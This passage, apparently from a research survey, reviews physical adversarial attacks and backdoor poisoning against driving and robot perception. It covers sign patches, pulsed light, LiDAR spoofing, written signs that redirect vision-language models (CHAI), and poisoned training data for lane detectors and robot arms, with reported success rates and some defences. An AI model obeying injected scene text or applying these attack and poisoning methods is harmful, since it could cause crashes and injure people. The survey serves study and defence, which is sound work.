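The researchers also built a defence that checks a detected object's light, surface, depth and surroundings in the image. It cut the success rate of phantom signs against seven detectors from 81–99.7% to 0.01%. A fleet operator could presumably run a similar check on recordings before training on them.

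### Less conspicuous sign patterns

Researchers have recently tried to make patterns that look ordinary to people but fool sign-recognition models the attacker has never seen. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DiffSign, a method that uses a text-to-image generator to produce images that resemble logos or graffiti but that sign detectors recognise as a stop sign or a speed limit. This is an appearing attack, so the attacker doesn't need to touch a real sign and could put the image on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van.

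Earlier attacks made with image generators were often easy to recognise. One method tended to leave the word "STOP" or a number in the picture, and 68% of people in a user study identified its images as traffic signs. DiffSign steers the generator away from such features and focuses the optimisation on the object instead of the whole scene. Ma and colleagues report that its physical images had an average success rate of 83.3% across different distances, angles, lighting conditions and types of sign. That is about 3.6 times the rate of the earlier generator method and 4.9 times that of a method that adjusts individual pixels.

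The attack also transferred across seven sign-recognition models and to the systems in two commercial cars. Ma and colleagues attribute this partly to the generator, because patterns built pixel by pixel tend to exploit quirks of the one model the attacker used. The 83.3% figure measures recognition rather than what a car would do. DiffSign caused an unnecessary emergency stop in every simulated driving test on the PASS platform, but a simulation may leave out checks that a production car would make.

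*The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a traffic sign patch designed to be hard for drivers to notice. It fits the sign's outer edge and matches the background's colour and texture, whereas most earlier patches cover the number or arrow that drivers look at. Ji and colleagues report success rates of up to 90%, some transfer between models, and similar performance when they photographed printed versions from different distances and angles.

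Their method treats sign recognition as image classification, which leaves open whether a detector would still find and read the sign in a street scene. The same gap weakened the 2017 stop-sign result. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that any patch has to be in place before the target arrives and may stay there for a long time, which gives people more chances to spot it. If a fleet records as it drives, a patch that stays up longer will also appear in more of its recordings.

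### Repeating patterns and stereo depth

Some vehicles and robots estimate distance with two cameras side by side. The software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them. Nearby points shift more than distant ones:

distance = focal length × gap between the cameras ÷ shift

A repeating pattern makes it difficult to find the same point in both cameras' images, because one stripe looks like the next. Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels, the cameras are 0.3 metres apart and the back of a van is 15 metres away. The correct shift between the two images is 20 pixels. If the van has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour and get a shift of 30 pixels, which would put the van at 10 metres, or 10 pixels, which would put it at 30 metres.

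The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes attacks that exploit this ambiguity. Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two Japanese universities, found the weakness in several sensors, in traditional matching algorithms and in AI models that estimate depth. When they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, an autonomous vehicle's perception system placed part of that surface closer than it was. A small pattern in the right position was enough, so an attacker wouldn't have to cover the whole scene.

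The university says the error is large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking, but its announcement doesn't include success rates or how often a moving car braked. The team used simulations as well as a real vehicle and real sensors at a controlled test site.

Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker. This makes the weakness easier to believe and an attack harder to recognise in a recording, because a striped surface is not suspicious. Rampazzi's team changed the matching method and the models directly instead of adding more examples of troublesome patterns to the training data.

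### Pulsed light and laser-activated patches

Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which merges several exposures taken in quick succession into one picture. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas and long ones in dark areas. The method relies on the lighting staying about the same throughout the sequence. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) disrupt this process with a rapidly pulsing light. The pulses add more light to some exposures than to others, so the merged picture may be too dark, too bright or low in contrast.

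The team compared the pulses with a steady light of the same measured brightness. Under the pulses, half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and a third of those from a Wyze security camera were at least 80% darker than under the steady light. The Wyze camera also switched on its spotlight or infrared mode in all ten trials with pulsed light, as it would in the dark, but never under steady or randomly flashing light.

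Several other cameras produced brighter pictures, and one lost contrast only in parts of the image. A camera without this kind of HDR also produced output at least 50% darker in 27% of frames, though the darkening seldom reached 80%. Some of the damage therefore comes from strong flashing in general, not only from the way HDR merges exposures.

The driving test used a comma 3X, a device that runs OpenPilot. The car was stationary, and the light was 3 metres directly in front of the camera. In 23% of the frames, the area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker than without the attack, and in the worst frame the cone's contrast with its background fell by 91%. The areas around a pedestrian and a speed limit sign became brighter, with glare and sometimes a dark band across the picture. OpenPilot normally displayed a red blocked path when an object was present, but under attack it displayed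 no path. Domeke and colleagues don't claim to know which part of the software was responsible.

These conditions strongly favoured the attacker. In the team's simulations, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres and stayed below roughly 8% in daylight. The team didn't test whether the attack would make a moving car brake, swerve or miss an obstacle.

Domeke and colleagues also summarise earlier attacks on cameras that read an image one row at a time. A light that changes while the camera is reading the rows can leave stripes in the picture, hide an object or make a traffic light appear a different colour. A person standing beside the camera wouldn't see the stripes, because they come from the timing of the readout.

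An attacker may also combine light with a printed patch that has little effect until a laser is switched on. The attacker could then target one car while letting most others pass normally. This is still an evasion attack, although the laser resembles a backdoor's trigger.

### Interference with cameras and LiDAR

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker that alters a camera's view without changing the objects in front of it. One sticker could affect every object the camera films, but the attacker must first get access to the vehicle's camera.

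An attacker can use electromagnetic interference to alter an image without touching the camera or sending light through its lens. A nearby transmitter induces currents in the camera's electronics, which can change pixel values on their way from the image sensor to the processor. Rows of the image may shift, disappear or take on false colours. The signal weakens with distance, and metal shielding reduces it further, so the attacker needs to be close or use a powerful transmitter.

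LiDAR spoofing exploits the way a scanner measures distance. The scanner emits a laser pulse and times its reflection, so a reflection after 100 nanoseconds means a surface about 15 metres away. An attacker who sends pulses into the scanner can create points where there is no surface, which may make the vehicle detect an object that isn't there (an appearing attack). Strong interference can also drown out the real reflections and remove an object from the point cloud. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) includes LiDAR among the parts of automated driving that adversarial attacks threaten. Hitting a small scanner on a moving car requires accurate aim, and many scanners now vary their pulses to make false reflections easier to reject.

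### What each attack leaves in the log

| Attack | What physically changes | How long it lasts | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers and printed signs | The sign, or another object near the road | Until someone removes it or it wears away | A faithful picture of an altered scene |
| Road stickers and patches | The road surface | Until someone removes them or traffic wears them away | A faithful picture of an altered scene |
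| Projections and screens | The light on a surface, or the image on a screen | While the device displays the object | A faithful picture, possibly in only a few frames |
| Repeating patterns | The surface of an object, or the light on it | As long as the pattern is there | Faithful images from both cameras, but a false depth estimate |
| Laser-activated patches | A surface and the light from a laser | The patch stays, but it works only while the laser is on | A faithful picture if the laser lights the patch, a corrupted one if it shines into the camera |
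| Stickers on a camera | What the camera can see through its lens | Until someone cleans the lens | A corrupted picture in every frame |
| Pulsed light into a camera | The light that reaches the image sensor | While the light is on and in view | A corrupted picture |
| Electromagnetic interference | The electrical signal inside the camera | While the transmitter is on and close enough | A corrupted picture |
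| LiDAR spoofing | The laser pulses that reach the scanner | While the attacker keeps aiming at the scanner | A corrupted point cloud, but normal camera images |

How long an attack stays visible has a large effect on how much logged data includes it. At 30 frames per second, a half-second phantom appears in 15 frames in the log of each car that passes at the right moment. A sticker can appear in the logs of every passing car for weeks.

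The data a vehicle stores also affects what an operator can recover. Engineers can recalculate depth with a better method if a car with stereo cameras keeps both original images, but not if it keeps only the false depth estimate. Damage from pulsed light is harder to undo because the camera merges its exposures before it outputs the picture. Domeke and colleagues measured the damage in video they exported from the comma 3X, and commercial cameras generally don't give access to the separate exposures that could be used to rebuild a clean image.

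Pulsed light doesn't affect radar or LiDAR, so a pedestrian who is invisible in a dark camera frame may still appear in the LiDAR point cloud. If an attacker projects an image of a pedestrian onto the road, the camera records a person where the LiDAR records only flat road. An operator who compares the two recordings has a good chance of finding the attack, but a vehicle that relies on cameras alone has no LiDAR data to compare.

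## Tests on commercial cars, complete driving agents and robots

An attack that works well against a single model often fails against a complete car. Three published attacks on sign detectors succeeded 51.6% of the time, on average, against research models they were not designed for. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried the same attacks on commercial cars, and the success rate fell to 6.67%. Robots and drones that rely on vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, have been much easier to fool. In recent tests, a written sign or rearranged ordinary objects misled most of them most of the time.

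A model-level test checks the output of one model, such as a sign detector, while a system-level test checks what the whole machine does. *AD²* (2026) also separates open-loop tests, which run the software on recorded drives, from closed-loop tests, in which the software's decisions affect what happens next. If the software commands a swerve during an open-loop test, the next frame still comes from the recording, in which the car stayed in its lane.

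*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gave an early measurement of the gap between fooling a detector and making a car run a stop sign. The team measured how well three earlier attacks hid real stop signs from detectors, then fed the results into a simulation of a complete driving system. The attacks had fooled the detectors between 5% and 71% of the time, but the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The team then redesigned the attacks to account for the rest of the driving system, focusing on the distances at which a car has to decide to brake, and the rate of violations rose to about 70%.

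### Four commercial cars

The 2024 study used four of these five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30 from 2023, and the Hyundai Tucson from 2024. Wang and colleagues agreed with the manufacturers not to say which four. One car displayed only stop signs, two displayed only speed limits and one displayed both, so there were five functions to attack.

The team chose the three hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests, including a later one from Eykholt's group. None of the code was public, so they rebuilt the attacks and checked them under the original conditions. Two performed about as well as originally reported, and the third performed better. The team computed each attack against two research detectors, which gave 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 combinations, and tested each combination three times.

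The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. The car started about 50 metres from a printed sign and drove past it at 5 mph. A driver needs the car to display a stop sign before passing it and a speed limit sign on passing it, so an attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign at that point.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car displayed the right sign every time. The other two were attacks on the stop-sign function of the car that reads both stop signs and speed limit signs, and they succeeded in all three runs. The same car read every altered speed limit sign correctly.

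Success against research models poorly predicted which attacks would work on commercial cars. One of the two successful patterns came from the method with the lowest reported transfer rate, 18.9%. The method with the highest, 89.8%, did not work on any of the cars, although its inventors had reported fooling an unnamed commercial vehicle.

The 6.67% is two combinations out of 30, the success rate for an attacker who picks a car, a sign and a pattern at random. An attacker who rents the vulnerable car and tries a few patterns first could expect a rate close to 100% against that car's stop-sign function. Three runs are also too few to rule out occasional success, because an attack that works 30% of the time would fail all three about a third of the time.

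Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by all five possible brands, but the team tested only one model from each of four brands, so it would be safer to treat the study as evidence about those four models.

### Signs that stay in memory

Three of the four cars had a feature that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation. Once the car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until it passes that position.

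Researchers parked each of three cars, showed it an ordinary sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. In every run, the car behaved as if the sign were still there when it drove past the empty spot. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

This makes hiding a sign much harder. If the detector recognises the sign at any moment during the approach, the car stores it and the attack has failed. An appearing attack has the opposite advantage, since one false detection is enough. Suppose there are *m* moments at which a detection could enter the memory, and the attack fools the detector at each of them with probability *x*, independently of the others:

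*P*(hiding attack succeeds) = *x*^*m*

*P*(appearing attack succeeds) = 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*

A one-second view was enough for the cars to store a sign, and at normal speeds a sign is in view for at least two to five seconds. With five moments, the results are:

| Success at each moment | Hiding attack on the whole car | Appearing attack on the whole car |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
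| 90% | 59% | 99.999% |

A model-level test would give both kinds of attack the same score in each row.

Independence is a strong assumption because the moments share the same sign, light and camera, so an attack that works at one will probably work at the next. If an attack with a 50% success rate at each moment always worked at all five or at none, both kinds would succeed half the time. Real attacks presumably fall between this extreme and full independence. Wang and colleagues partly allow for the dependence between moments by measuring success separately at each distance before multiplying the rates.

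They printed the attacks, measured them outdoors against research detectors and applied this kind of calculation. One hiding attack's success rate fell from an average of 87.1% per frame to 45.1% over the whole approach. The rates for the other two fell from 56.8% to 6.6% and from 47.5% to 5.2%. These attacks assumed full knowledge of the detector. Against unfamiliar detectors, one method's hiding version succeeded 12.4% of the time and its appearing version 64.2%.

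Memory can't fully explain why the cars resisted, because the only car the team fooled has memory and the one car without it resisted every attack. The cars' detectors may differ too much from the research models used to compute the patterns.

Wang's team tested only hiding attacks on the cars. Ma and colleagues tested appearing attacks, which make a system detect a sign that isn't there, using their DiffSign images. They report a 97% success rate across two commercial systems. This fits the calculation, but the two studies also used different patterns and conditions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of memory.

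Cars also have a shorter-term memory for vehicles and pedestrians. Tracking software typically starts to follow an object only after several consecutive detections and drops it only after several misses. According to *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an attack on the detector alone would need a success rate of at least 98% over 60 consecutive frames to have a serious effect. The paper's attack exploits the tracker instead. A screen on the back of a car shows a pattern for a few frames, which shifts the car's detected position sideways. The tracker estimates that the car is moving that way and continues the false path after the detections return to normal.

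The attack worked in 79% of tests with a real vehicle and caused collisions in 72.5% of simulated runs. Although the attacker needed full knowledge of the detector, the results show that memory that protects a car from brief errors can also make those errors last longer.

### False detections and missed ones in the log

A hiding attack that fails against the car may still produce bad training data. Suppose a detector misses an altered stop sign in 80 frames and recognises it in 20. A car with spatial memorisation displays the sign, so the attack fails, but the log contains 80 frames in which the stop sign was not detected. Training the next model on those frame-by-frame results would teach it not to detect the sign. Labelling software that follows the sign through the whole clip could use the other 20 frames to fill in the 80 missing labels.

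Wang and colleagues could observe only what the cars displayed, so they could not tell in how many frames, if any, the 28 failed combinations fooled the detectors.

In an appearing attack, one false detection can put a stop sign in the car's memory for the rest of the approach. If the company stores that memory as labels, the labels will include the false sign even in frames where the detector found nothing. Tracking the sign through the clip would make this worse, because it would spread the error to other frames just as it spreads a correct detection.

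People are also more likely to notice attacks that cause false detections than attacks that cause missed ones. A driver may intervene when the car brakes for a sign that isn't there, but has no reason to when the car displays the right sign, even if its detector missed the sign in most frames. Engineers are therefore more likely to know that a recorded false detection is an error, while missed detections could enter the training data unnoticed.

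### Complete driving agents in simulation

A driving agent is all the software that turns sensor data into driving commands, including the ordinary code around the models. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three agents that other researchers had entered in a public competition on CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They placed patches resembling printed ones in the simulated scene and left the agents' code and weights unchanged.

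The three agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, drive from camera images. Rails predicts driving commands directly. The models in TCP and NEAT can predict waypoints, which are positions the car should pass through, and a controller works out the steering and speed from them. Under a GPS-based rule, both of these agents ignore the waypoints and steer towards the planned route if the waypoints point too far away from the next position on it.

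Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three agents. The team had to correct for the simulator's lighting and the camera's limited resolution when computing them. A patch made without the lighting correction had no effect on TCP.

Patches designed to steer the car off course failed against the driving agents TCP and NEAT, although they did fool the agents' models. On a straight road, TCP's model predicted waypoints leading left into the opposite lane, but the car drove straight on. The car also stayed in its lane when the researchers simulated a perfect attack by replacing the model's prediction with a constant left turn. The patch caused a lane violation only after they switched off TCP's rules. NEAT resisted the patch even without its rules, probably because of its controller.

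Wong and colleagues calculate that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. Neither agent had a comparable safeguard against stopping, perhaps because a stationary car is still on its route. Earlier research had found that the rules can also cause errors in normal driving.

The result also affects what a fleet would learn. If an attack stops the car, the log shows it braking on an empty road, which is a false label for a policy that learns from recorded actions. If a steering attack corrupts the model's waypoints but fails to change the steering, the recorded steering is still a correct label, but a company that trains on the stored waypoints copies the error.

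The study covered only two locations and assumed the attacker had full knowledge of each model. The team also turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches, so the tests left out the shadows and glare that would affect a real patch.

An attack must usually last long enough to affect the car's movement. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) used the CARLA simulator to test a flower pattern that detectors mistake for a stop sign. The pattern stopped the car when it replaced the face of a real stop sign, but on one pedestrian's T-shirt it was too small and never stopped the car in ten runs. Splitting the pattern across two pedestrians' T-shirts also failed while they stood still. When they walked beside the slow-moving car and kept the pattern in view, the car stopped in up to half of the runs.

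Two other papers attacked newer kinds of driving model, but in their tests the models' errors did not affect the car's next view. *Off the Rails* (2026) used recorded drives to test planners that generate possible paths and choose among them. A fixed patch produced a collision rate of 13.6%, compared with 38.4% for an attack that could alter the image files differently in each frame. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) reports success rates of 73.5% to 76.0% against three vision-language driving models. It judged the models' answers on frames captured from CARLA, so no controller or GPS rule could overrule them.

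### Written signs that give orders

A vision-language model can read text in a scene and may treat it as an instruction. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used this to misdirect drones and vehicles with signs that people can also read. A language model suggests short phrases and gets feedback on which ones worked. A search program then chooses the phrase and colours that most often produce the wrong decision across a set of images. The attacker can't see inside the target model but can query it, and knows the instructions its operator gave it.

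The team tested GPT-4o and a smaller open model, InternVL2.5, on several tasks. In one, a drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing. Another used CloudTrack, which helps a drone find a particular vehicle, in this case a police car. The third used DriveLM, which answers questions about a road scene before choosing a driving action. The team also printed signs to test a small robotic car. Another robotic vehicle was in its path, so the right command was to stop.

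| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing, new images | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car, new images | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving decisions, new images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

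The figures are the share of answers that matched the attacker's goal. InternVL often gave the dangerous answer even without a sign, so the columns without a sign are needed for comparison. In the driving test, the sign raised its rate by only about 18 percentage points.

Wording had more effect than appearance, but the best results needed both. In the landing test with GPT-4o, signs with optimised colours but poorly chosen words succeeded 6.3% of the time, while signs with well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time. Combining well-chosen words with optimised colours raised the success rate to 72.8% on the images used to design the sign. The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English.

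In one test with the robotic car, GPT-4o wrote in its explanation that driving forward could cause a collision, but then gave the sign as a reason to think it was safe to proceed. The model had recognised the obstacle, so a better object detector might not have helped.

The results for the robotic car come from photographs taken with its camera. They show how often the model gave the wrong command, but a separate collision sensor might have stopped a real vehicle. The best closed-loop evidence comes from a drone simulator. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. When a sign declared the debris-covered roof safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs, even as height, angle and lighting changed.

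Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at ignoring such signs. Burbano and colleagues also used general-purpose models without further training for driving or flying.

A person labelling these recordings would probably notice the trick, but a vision-language model labelling them might follow the sign too. If the model is asked a different question, such as where the obstacles are, an order to proceed may not affect its answer.

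### Ordinary objects in dangerous places

A robot can also cause an accident when it recognises everything correctly. *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who only rearrange objects already in the room. If a robot is told to clear a desk, for example, an attacker could put a heavy object on top of the book it will pull out first. The robots in the study had no backdoor, and the objects had no special pattern on them.

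Each test has three versions. The usual action completes the task without harm in the safe scene but causes an accident in the trap scene. The "null-trap" scene contains the same objects as the trap scene in an equally unusual but harmless arrangement. For example, the heavy object might stand beside the book. This control helps separate the effect of the danger from the effect of an unfamiliar scene.

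The team built 143 such sets in simulation and tested seven robot models. Five were action policies, including four vision-language-action models, and two were world models, which predict how a scene will change. The models caused an accident in 78.6% to 92.9% of trap scenes but in no more than 1.4% of null-trap scenes. In over 90% of the pairs, a model's first eight actions were identical in the safe scene and the trap. Ten people viewed images from 30 of the scenes and judged whether the action was dangerous with 95.7% accuracy.

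Liu and colleagues then ran three of the models on physical robots, with 140 trials per model for each version of the scene. The robots triggered 82.4% of the traps and caused accidents in 1.2% of the null-trap scenes. They completed the task safely in only 59.0% of the safe scenes, so their baseline performance was not especially good, but the controls still show that the arrangement mattered.

An object balanced on a book is a clear case of an attack by rearrangement. Other traps fit that description less well because much of the danger comes from the robot's movement or the task itself, as when a robot grips a bottle too shallowly or is told to put plastic in a heated pan.

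A log of one of these accidents would contain accurate images, and a person could label every object correctly, but the recorded action would be a mistake. If a robot learns by imitation and nobody marks the attempt as a failure, the recording becomes an example of pulling out a book that supports something heavy. Many operators would presumably discard the attempt, though, because a falling object is fairly easy to notice.

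### From these recordings to the next model

None of these studies tested what happens when a fleet records an attack and later trains on the recording. Wang's team had no access to the cars' recordings, and Wong's team attacked agents with fixed weights. Burbano and colleagues left training against their signs to future work. An operator therefore can't tell from the success rates in these studies whether the next model would be worse.

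*EnvTrap* comes closest, because Liu and colleagues trained models on trap scenes as a defence. They trained a separate vision-language model on labelled examples to recognise dangerous actions, then used it to block those actions. This guard cut the share of traps that the physical robots triggered from 82.4% to 19.5%. They also trained a robot policy on examples of safe behaviour. In simulation, without a guard, this policy still triggered 49.3% of traps and completed only 37.9% of the safe tasks.

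In both cases, the researchers chose the recordings and supplied the right answers. Their dataset also contains recordings of robots setting off the traps. Liu and colleagues don't report training a policy on those recordings as if they were good demonstrations, which would show whether another robot could learn to repeat the accidents.

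## Experiments that edit the training data of driving and robot models

Researchers have planted backdoors in driving and robot models by editing a small part of the training data. The triggers can be real objects, such as a pair of traffic cones beside a lane or a blue cup on a table. Most of these experiments used a physical trigger but poisoned the data digitally. *BadNets* did the same in 2017, when Gu and colleagues planted a backdoor by editing stored images and labels, then activated it with a real Post-it note.

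A physical trigger is an object or condition in the scene that activates a backdoor in the model. Physical delivery means that poisoned examples enter the training set through a vehicle's or robot's own recordings, without anyone editing files. An attacker with access only to the street needs both. Experiments on lane detectors and robot arms have mostly demonstrated physical triggers. The researchers delivered the poison by changing stored images, labels or actions, or by controlling the training process.

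### Traffic cones and false lane lines

Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, planted backdoors in software that finds lane lines. Their attacker is a dishonest data supplier or labelling company that can put altered images into the training set but doesn't control training or know which lane-detection algorithm the customer will use. An attacker could plausibly be in this position because developers often pay outside companies to label their data.

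The trigger was two traffic cones close together in the neighbouring lane, one upright and one on its side. Cones are common on roads, but the team didn't find this arrangement in the driving datasets they inspected, so it would rarely set off the backdoor by accident.

In the false-annotation version, the team inserted the cones into training images and redrew a lane line so that it led into the next lane. They altered between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training images in the public TuSimple dataset, then trained four lane detectors published between 2018 and 2021. They measured the effect by comparing the correct direction of travel with the direction implied by the detected lanes.

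With 20 altered images, or 0.6% of the training set, the average error on images with cones was between 16° and 25°, depending on the detector. Detectors trained on clean data were off by about 1° to 3° on the same images. A 20° error would take a car 3.6 metres sideways, roughly the width of a lane, for every 10 metres forward. Using 100 altered images increased the error by at most 5°. On images without cones, the poisoned detectors were about as accurate as the clean ones.

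The paper's introduction gives a success rate of about 96% with less than 3% of the data poisoned, but the paper reports its detailed results as angles. In the appendix, Han and colleagues also calculate a conventional success rate and describe it as "very low". They explain that this measure counts every lane line in the image, while the attack affects only the car's own lane. The angles are therefore better evidence than the 96%.

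A person checking the labels could notice a lane line that leads across the road. The image-scaling version avoids this by exploiting the way lane detectors shrink images before processing them. Shrinking an image from 1,280 × 720 pixels to 320 × 180 leaves one pixel for every sixteen. If the software kept only one of the sixteen, an attacker could choose the entire small image by changing about 6% of the large one. Common methods blend neighbouring pixels instead, which makes the attacker's calculation harder but doesn't remove the weakness.

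For example, Han's team started with an image of a right-hand bend and its correct label. They altered the pixels so that the full-size image still looked like a right-hand bend with no cones, but the small version showed a left-hand bend with the two cones. A human checker would approve the full-size image, but the detector trained on the small one, for which the label was wrong. This method produced average errors of 21° to 35°.

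The attacker has to know how the customer's software shrinks images, but only a few methods are common, and the team suggests adding poisoned images for each one. Someone with access only to the street couldn't deliver this poison, because it depends on the exact values of individual pixels. A camera wouldn't reproduce those values from a printed pattern, and lossy compression would probably disturb them.

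Han and colleagues also tested the backdoors with real cones on a Baidu Apollo development car and a small unmanned ground vehicle. In one run, the smaller vehicle misidentified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, turned left and hit the trees beside the road. They give examples and videos but no success rate, so the tests show that the backdoor can work on a road but not how often it does.

### Mud on the road and cars labelled as road

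Later work made the trigger less conspicuous. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a small patch of mud or a traffic cone to road scenes. They placed it on the part of the road where a change would most affect the detector's output. The attacker needs the training data and must know which model the victim will use. The team altered 10% of the images and gave them false labels in which the lanes were missing, shifted sideways or rotated.

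On TuSimple, which consists of motorway scenes, the mud trigger's average success rate ranged from 81% to 95% across four detectors. On CULane, a larger dataset with busy city streets, it ranged from 67% to 76%. Accuracy on clean images fell by no more than 3.1 percentage points. The team also tested their own version of Han's attack, which succeeded 63% to 69% of the time on CULane. This is well below 96%, but the two papers used different measures, and Liao's team also changed the trigger.

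For a physical test, Liao and colleagues took 100 photographs with real cones at four closed-road sites, by day and at night. The lane-shifting attack worked in 57% of cases, compared with 74% on edited images. Adding artificial rain, blur or obstructions to the photographs reduced the rate further, to between 45% and 49%. The team calls these drops slight, but the resulting rates are at least a third lower than on edited images.

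Semantic segmentation models label every pixel of an image as road, car, person and so on. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who can alter some of the training images and their pixel labels but has no access to the victim's model. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data and uses it to choose the trigger, a small, partly transparent shape.

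In the main tests, the backdoors relabelled cars as road (a hiding attack), road as cars (an appearing attack), cars as people, or pavement as road. Success rates across three models ranged from 91% to 98%.

Zhang and colleagues say that the attacks largely preserved performance on clean data, but one model, PSPNet, fell from 0.59 to as low as 0.49 on clean images in a score of how well predicted regions overlap the real ones. Engineers might notice a drop of that size if they compared the new model with the previous release.

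The team also made the backdoors more selective. In one version, only the car with the trigger disappeared, and other cars in the same image remained. In another, the backdoor worked only on red cars with the trigger, so an engineer who found the trigger and tested it on a blue car would see nothing unusual. These selective attacks succeeded about 90% of the time or more in most settings.

The attack made the model label 94% of car pixels as road, but only 1% of train pixels, which the team attributes to the small number of trains in the dataset. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could print the trigger as a sticker, but their success rates come from edited images, in which researchers control the trigger's position and transparency. Moving the trigger from the centre of a car to somewhere outside the car reduced the success rate from 94% to 70%.

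### Robots that carry out a different task

A robot demonstration typically contains camera images, an instruction and a sequence of movements, and an attacker can alter any of them. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared existing attacks on vision-language-action models and introduced a backdoor called BackdoorVLA. In 4% of the demonstrations, they inserted an object into the images, added a code word to the instruction and replaced the movements with those for another task. They otherwise trained the models normally.

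The attack counted as successful only if the robot carried out the attacker's whole sequence of actions. The results in simulation were:

| Model | Normal tasks completed without the trigger | Attacker's task completed with object and code word | Attacker's task completed when the trigger was an object alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 87.6% | 75.4% | 50.4% |
| SpatialVLA | 61.0% | 51.6% | 46.8% |
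| π0-fast | 75.5% | 48.2% | 41.5% |

The last column is the most relevant to physical attacks, because someone who can enter the room can put an object on the table but may not be able to change the instruction. A code word alone worked better than either, averaging 66.7% success. On the set with the longest tasks, the combined trigger succeeded only 28% of the time, partly because each task had few demonstrations.

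Li's team also tested the backdoor on a physical Franka robot arm. When a blue cube was on the table and the code word was in the instruction, the arm carried out the attacker's task in half of the trials. In one version, the task was to put a piece of fried chicken in a bin, and in another, to put it on a plate. Without the trigger, the arm completed 60% of its normal tasks.

They also tried a printed evasion patch on the arm and reported a 42.5% success rate. That figure counts every failed task as a success for the attacker, so if a robot fails 40% of its tasks anyway, the attack's success rate would be 40% even with no attack. BackdoorVLA's 50% is stronger evidence, because a robot is unlikely to carry out the attacker's task by accident.

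*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* reports higher success with less poisoned data, but the attacker controls the training process as well as the data. At 1% poisoning, there are 99 clean demonstrations for every poisoned one, and in ordinary training the updates that teach the backdoor often conflict with those that teach the normal task. The attacker therefore trains the two behaviours partly separately and then merges them into one model, which reduced the share of conflicting updates from 68% to 38%. The attacker also uses a copy of the model to optimise the trigger's size, position and surface pattern.

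Across four models and four sets of simulated tasks, the robot completed the attacker's task 78.2% of the time when the trigger was present. BackdoorVLA reached 15.5% in the same comparison. Li and colleagues had reported 61% for OpenVLA with 2% poisoning, so either a small increase in poisoning makes a large difference or the two test set-ups differ in an important way. Success on normal tasks fell by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

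An experiment with one of the models suggests that the design of the trigger mattered more than control over training. The full method succeeded 86.4% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the optimised trigger with more conventional training and 20.4% for an ordinary trigger object. An attacker who can only contribute data might therefore succeed fairly often with an optimised trigger, provided they have a copy of the model to design it on.

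The physical test used another robot arm and four tasks, each with 200 clean demonstrations and two poisoned ones. The trigger was an extra blue cup, which the backdoored robot was meant to place on a white plate regardless of its instruction. It did so in 46 of 80 trials (57.5%) and failed its assigned task in 72. Without the extra cup, it completed 60% of its normal tasks, compared with 62.5% for a robot trained only on clean data. Normal performance was mediocre even with clean training data, and the backdoor had little effect on it.

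Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, used the robot arm's starting position as the trigger. They assume an attacker who can edit the training data but doesn't know the victim's model or control its training. They poisoned 10% of the demonstrations, or about ten of the 100 in each task's dataset, by slightly changing the recorded starting position and reversing every movement.

Guo and colleagues tested five models on five tasks with a low-cost physical arm. When the arm started in the chosen position, it failed its task between 89.5% and 98.3% of the time. Success from the normal starting position fell by at most 3.7 percentage points. Two earlier backdoors with visible triggers succeeded only 36% to 76% of the time in the same physical tests, although in simulation they often did about as well as the new method. They attribute the difference to changes in lighting, viewpoint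 and background, which don't affect the arm's joint angles.

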